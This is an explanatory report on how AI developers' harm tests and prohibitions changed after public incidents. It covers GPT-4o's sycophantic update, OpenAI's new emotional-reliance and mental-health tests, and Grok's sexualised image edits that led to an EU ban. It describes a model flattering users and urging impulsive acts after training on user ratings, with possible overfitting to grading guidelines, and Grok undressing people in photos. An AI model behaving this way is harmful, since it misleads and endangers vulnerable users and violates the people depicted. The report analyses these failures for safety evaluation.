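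The team also needs rules for retiring entries, because a list that only grows will eventually be too long to test on any budget. The clearest case is a harm that has become impossible, such as wrong grocery orders after the team removes the ordering feature. Clean tests are a weaker reason. Three releases with no failures in 300 conversations each don't amount to 900 tests of the current assistant, because each version may behave differently. The team might still retire a mild harm after several clean releases with no user complaints, but it should keep a severe one, such as food restriction, and test it less often. It should archive each retired entry with its definition, test conversations and reason for retirement, so that testers can reuse this material if the harm reappears.

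## Have newly found harms changed what is tested and prohibited?

OpenAI added tests for two kinds of harm after they became public problems with ChatGPT in 2025. The EU banned a third kind in 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised images. People already knew that AI could cause all three harms, but OpenAI and the EU made these changes only after the harms had reached the public.

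### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

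The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals in training. Training makes highly rewarded replies more likely, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

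Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experts who tried the model by hand were not explicitly told to look for sycophancy, though some said its behaviour felt slightly off. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version.

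A trial like this can favour a sycophantic model. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes a Stanford experiment in which more than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and hypothetical situations with chatbots. People who got sycophantic replies felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument, yet they rated the replies more highly. A developer that counts thumbs-up ratings will therefore record such a chatbot as an improvement.

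OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for its models already discouraged it. The update did well in tests but made a few testers uneasy. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, three days after the first users got the update. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day, so the update was fully withdrawn about five days after it first reached users.

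On 2 May, OpenAI announced new release rules. Behavioural problems such as deception, hallucination or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even if user trials look good and the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. Under this rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models before release, and publish known limitations with each update.

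Outsiders can't easily check how OpenAI applies the rules. The two GPT-5.5 system cards from spring 2026, which report the developer's safety tests, have no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results. Its mental health tests also now cover part of the problem, replies that affirm a user's delusions.

### Emotional reliance and mental health emergencies

In its review of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI named harm to mental health and emotional over-reliance as possible dangers of sycophancy. It also said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. OpenAI already tested models' replies about suicide and self-harm. It was also researching emotional reliance, but hadn't made this research part of its release process.

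When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still working on better tests for emotional distress. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. On 27 October it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the baseline safety tests for future models. This was 178 days after the review of 2 May, and the research had begun even earlier.

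OpenAI also estimated how many users were affected. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, using a total of 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

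The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve, and that a detector for signs this rare may flag more false cases than real ones.

The detector's error rates could greatly change the estimate, as a hypothetical example shows. If the detector flags 0.07 percent of users, catches 90 percent of those with signs of psychosis or mania, and wrongly flags 4 in 10,000 of the others, the true share is about 0.03 percent, or roughly 270,000 people. If it flags the same share but raises no false alarms and misses half of the cases, the true number is about 1.1 million. OpenAI did not give the detector's miss rate or false-alarm rate with its estimates.

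The estimates count people who show signs of distress, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Many would have been in distress anyway. About one in eight young adults in the US seriously considered suicide in 2024, according to a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure cited by Platformer. A chatbot may comfort some of these people and worsen the distress of others, and the estimates can't distinguish between the two groups.

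### Did the new tests show an improvement?

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores in 13 categories for the August and October versions of GPT-5. The August version scored lowest in the two new categories, with 27 percent for mental health, as mentioned earlier, and 50.7 percent for emotional reliance. Its next lowest score was 65.3 percent, for threatening harassment. OpenAI built the test sets in all 13 categories around conversations that its models had handled badly, so low scores were partly by design. But the company had more time to improve its models in the older categories.

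The October version did far better in both, scoring 97.6 percent for emotional reliance. OpenAI also estimated how far the rate of bad replies fell in real use and asked clinicians to rate replies. The table shows the drop measured by each method.

| Kind of conversation | Automated test | Real use | Clinicians' ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health emergencies | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | 80% | 42% |
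| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |

The first two methods compared the August and October versions of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the October version with the older GPT-4o. This may explain some of the differences. Even so, the two harms with new tests improved most on the automated test and least in the clinicians' ratings. OpenAI used the same detailed guidelines to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to meet the guidelines better than to satisfy clinicians. The clinicians also agreed with one another on a reply only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

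### Are the tests still in use?

OpenAI still reported results for harder versions of both tests in 2026. A language model now simulates a distressed user and responds to the tested model, and a judge checks every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives the share of acceptable replies for the Thinking models and GPT-5.5.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
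| Mental health | 75.3% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 85.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Self-harm | 90.4% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 93.7% |

A model that scores 98.1 percent on single replies can still give a bad reply in many long conversations. If failures were independent, a conversation with twenty replies would have about a 32 percent chance of containing at least one bad reply. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real chance is likely lower.

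OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports that the score for emotional reliance fell from 99.5 percent for the previous Instant model to 96.3 percent for the new one. OpenAI found that the drop wasn't statistically significant and saw no increase in bad replies in a trial with users. It promised to investigate why its tests and the trial gave different results.

In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reported separate tests for users under 18 for the first time. By September, ten months after OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to its list of harms, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reported tests of both for users in general. It also listed emotional reliance as one of six categories in the tests for users under 18, and the standard for emotional reliance was stricter for teenagers.

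A bad score doesn't necessarily stop a release. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than its predecessor on two older categories. The share of acceptable replies fell from 86.7 to 70.3 percent for gore and from 85.7 to 80.6 percent for sexual content. OpenAI released it with an extra safeguard against graphic sexual content and with further protections for users it believed to be under 18.

The blogger thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that the tests check only whether a reply violates OpenAI's policy, when the most important question is whether it helps or harms the user. For example, a reply that gives a hotline number and ends the conversation could comply with the policy but leave the person worse off.

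### Counting sexualised images made with Grok

Grok can reply to posts on X, Musk's social network, and edit the pictures in them. From late December 2025, growing numbers of users asked it to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could collect and count them.

Bouchaud (2026, *Grok Unleashed*) collected about 20,000 of these images from 25 December to 1 January for the research group AI Forensics, which published the findings on 5 January as *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*. Other estimates followed within weeks.

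| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 6,700 an hour |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million |
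| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% of images, or 3 million |

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported Oh's count. The New York Times (2026) reported its own estimate, which averages about 8,300 images an hour over its period, and one from CCDH, a British non-profit, which averages about 11,400. The three hourly figures differ by less than a factor of two, although they are based on different definitions and days.

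CCDH based its estimate of 3 million sexualised images on a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million, which AI helped classify. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised. Each sampled image represents about 231 in the full set, which gives the total of 3 million. With a sample this large, the error due to chance is only about 30,000 either way.

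CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images depicted children. This implies about 101 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true total between about 19,000 and 28,000.

Neither range accounts for classification errors, and the definition of a sexualised image probably affects the estimates more than chance does. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH also didn't look at the original photographs or the users' requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. CCDH's figure therefore isn't a count of non-consensual images of real people, although many accounts have treated it as one.

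### What X and governments did

X restricted image editing to paying users on 9 January, four days after AI Forensics published its findings, and added more restrictions on 14 January. Non-subscribers could still edit images and undress people in them, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people after the second restrictions.

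Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Indonesia and Malaysia announced they would block Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026).

The EU added a ban on software for undressing people in photographs to its AI Act after images from Grok caused an outcry. Such software had been spreading since 2017, but the act's original prohibitions, which first applied in February 2025, didn't include it. They covered uses such as social scoring and certain kinds of facial recognition. When the outcry began, the EU was already revising the act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, so lawmakers could add the ban without starting a new law. The Council, which represents national governments, put a ban in its version on 13 March 2026, and Parliament had already approved a similar one. The two reached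 a political agreement on 7 May, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It also covers images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without their consent. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) lists the three things that it forbids:

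- selling a system designed to make such content
- selling any system without reasonable safety measures against it
- using a system to make it.

The second of these matters most for testing. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that it applies to general-purpose image generators. It therefore affects companies that never intended their product for this use. A company can hardly know whether its safeguards are reasonable without testing them, so in practice the ban should put this harm on the risk list of every company that sells an image generator in the EU.

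The legal definition is narrower than those researchers used to count Grok's images. AI Forensics counted people in minimal attire, and the best-known examples include a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. Such a picture may not show intimate parts or explicit activity, so the ban may not cover some of the images that led to it. The European Commission's draft guidelines on how the ban applies are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

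### Is the ban working?

It is too early to tell. Breaking the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping undressing apps off their services.

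On the same day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank quoted in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities meant to enforce the act. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to push large companies to think more about safeguards. The ban will be harder to enforce against websites hosted outside the EU.

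### How the cases compare

| | Sycophancy | Emotional reliance and mental health | Images made with Grok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who noticed | Some expert testers, then users | OpenAI's researchers | Users of X and outside researchers |
| Earlier status | Known, but not in release tests | Known, but not in release tests | Known since 2017; xAI's earlier testing is unclear |
| Start of count | Release of the update, 24 April 2025 | OpenAI's review, 2 May 2025 | First report by AI Forensics, 5 January 2026 |
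| First fix | 3 days | 154 days | 4 days, partial |
| New test or ban | 8 days, as a promise | 178 days, as a promise for future models | 331 days |

The length of each delay depends on the starting date. The EU banned undressing software about nine years after it began to spread in 2017. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the full delay for sycophancy, because the record doesn't show when the company's staff first discussed the risk.

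In at least the two OpenAI cases, the company already knew about the harms but didn't test for them before release, so a longer risk list wouldn't have been enough. Developers can reduce such failures by checking which known harms have no test, as well as by searching for new harms.

Public attention seems to have mattered in all three cases. Testers' doubts didn't stop the GPT-4o update, but users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it within days. Grok's images were public, so outsiders could measure the problem without the company's help. Private ChatGPT conversations are much harder to study, and only OpenAI could estimate how many users showed signs of distress. OpenAI's reason for adding the mental health tests is less clear. The company cited the growing use of ChatGPT for personal advice, but the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide were also suing it at the time.

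These cases can't show how risk lists usually change. Harms that testers find and teams quickly add to the list rarely make the news, so well-known cases will overrepresent harms that testing missed. Two of the three cases also rely mainly on OpenAI's own account. That account is more convincing about what went wrong than about how well the fixes worked, because the failures were embarrassing to admit.

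A new test also doesn't prove that a harm has declined. Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new estimates of affected users within a year, so that outsiders could see whether the changes had helped. The scores in the 2026 system cards can't show this, because they come from difficult simulated conversations. OpenAI has also warned that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. It could make them comparable by applying the old and new methods to the same month of conversations.

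### Comparing incident records with risk lists

Researchers could get more systematic evidence by collecting a year's reported incidents and comparing each with the developer's risk list as it stood the day before the incident. Suppose that, of 200 incidents, 150 match an entry that had a test, 40 match an entry without a test, and 10 match no entry. Incidents involving listed but untested harms would then be four times as common as those involving unlisted harms, and developers would gain more from writing the missing tests than from extending their lists. The 150 incidents that occurred despite a test would need a separate explanation, such as a weak test or a decision to release the model anyway.

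The comparison has two main difficulties. Developers would have to keep and share dated versions of their lists, since a list updated after an incident will always seem to have covered it. The researchers would also need a rule for what counts as a match. For example, the GPT-4o update would fall under an entry called "harm to mental health" but not one called "encouraging self-harm".

Incident records can also contain errors. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all 3 million images in the Grok case as non-consensual, although CCDH had not determined whether they all were. A researcher who relied on it would identify the kind of harm correctly but miscount the cases.
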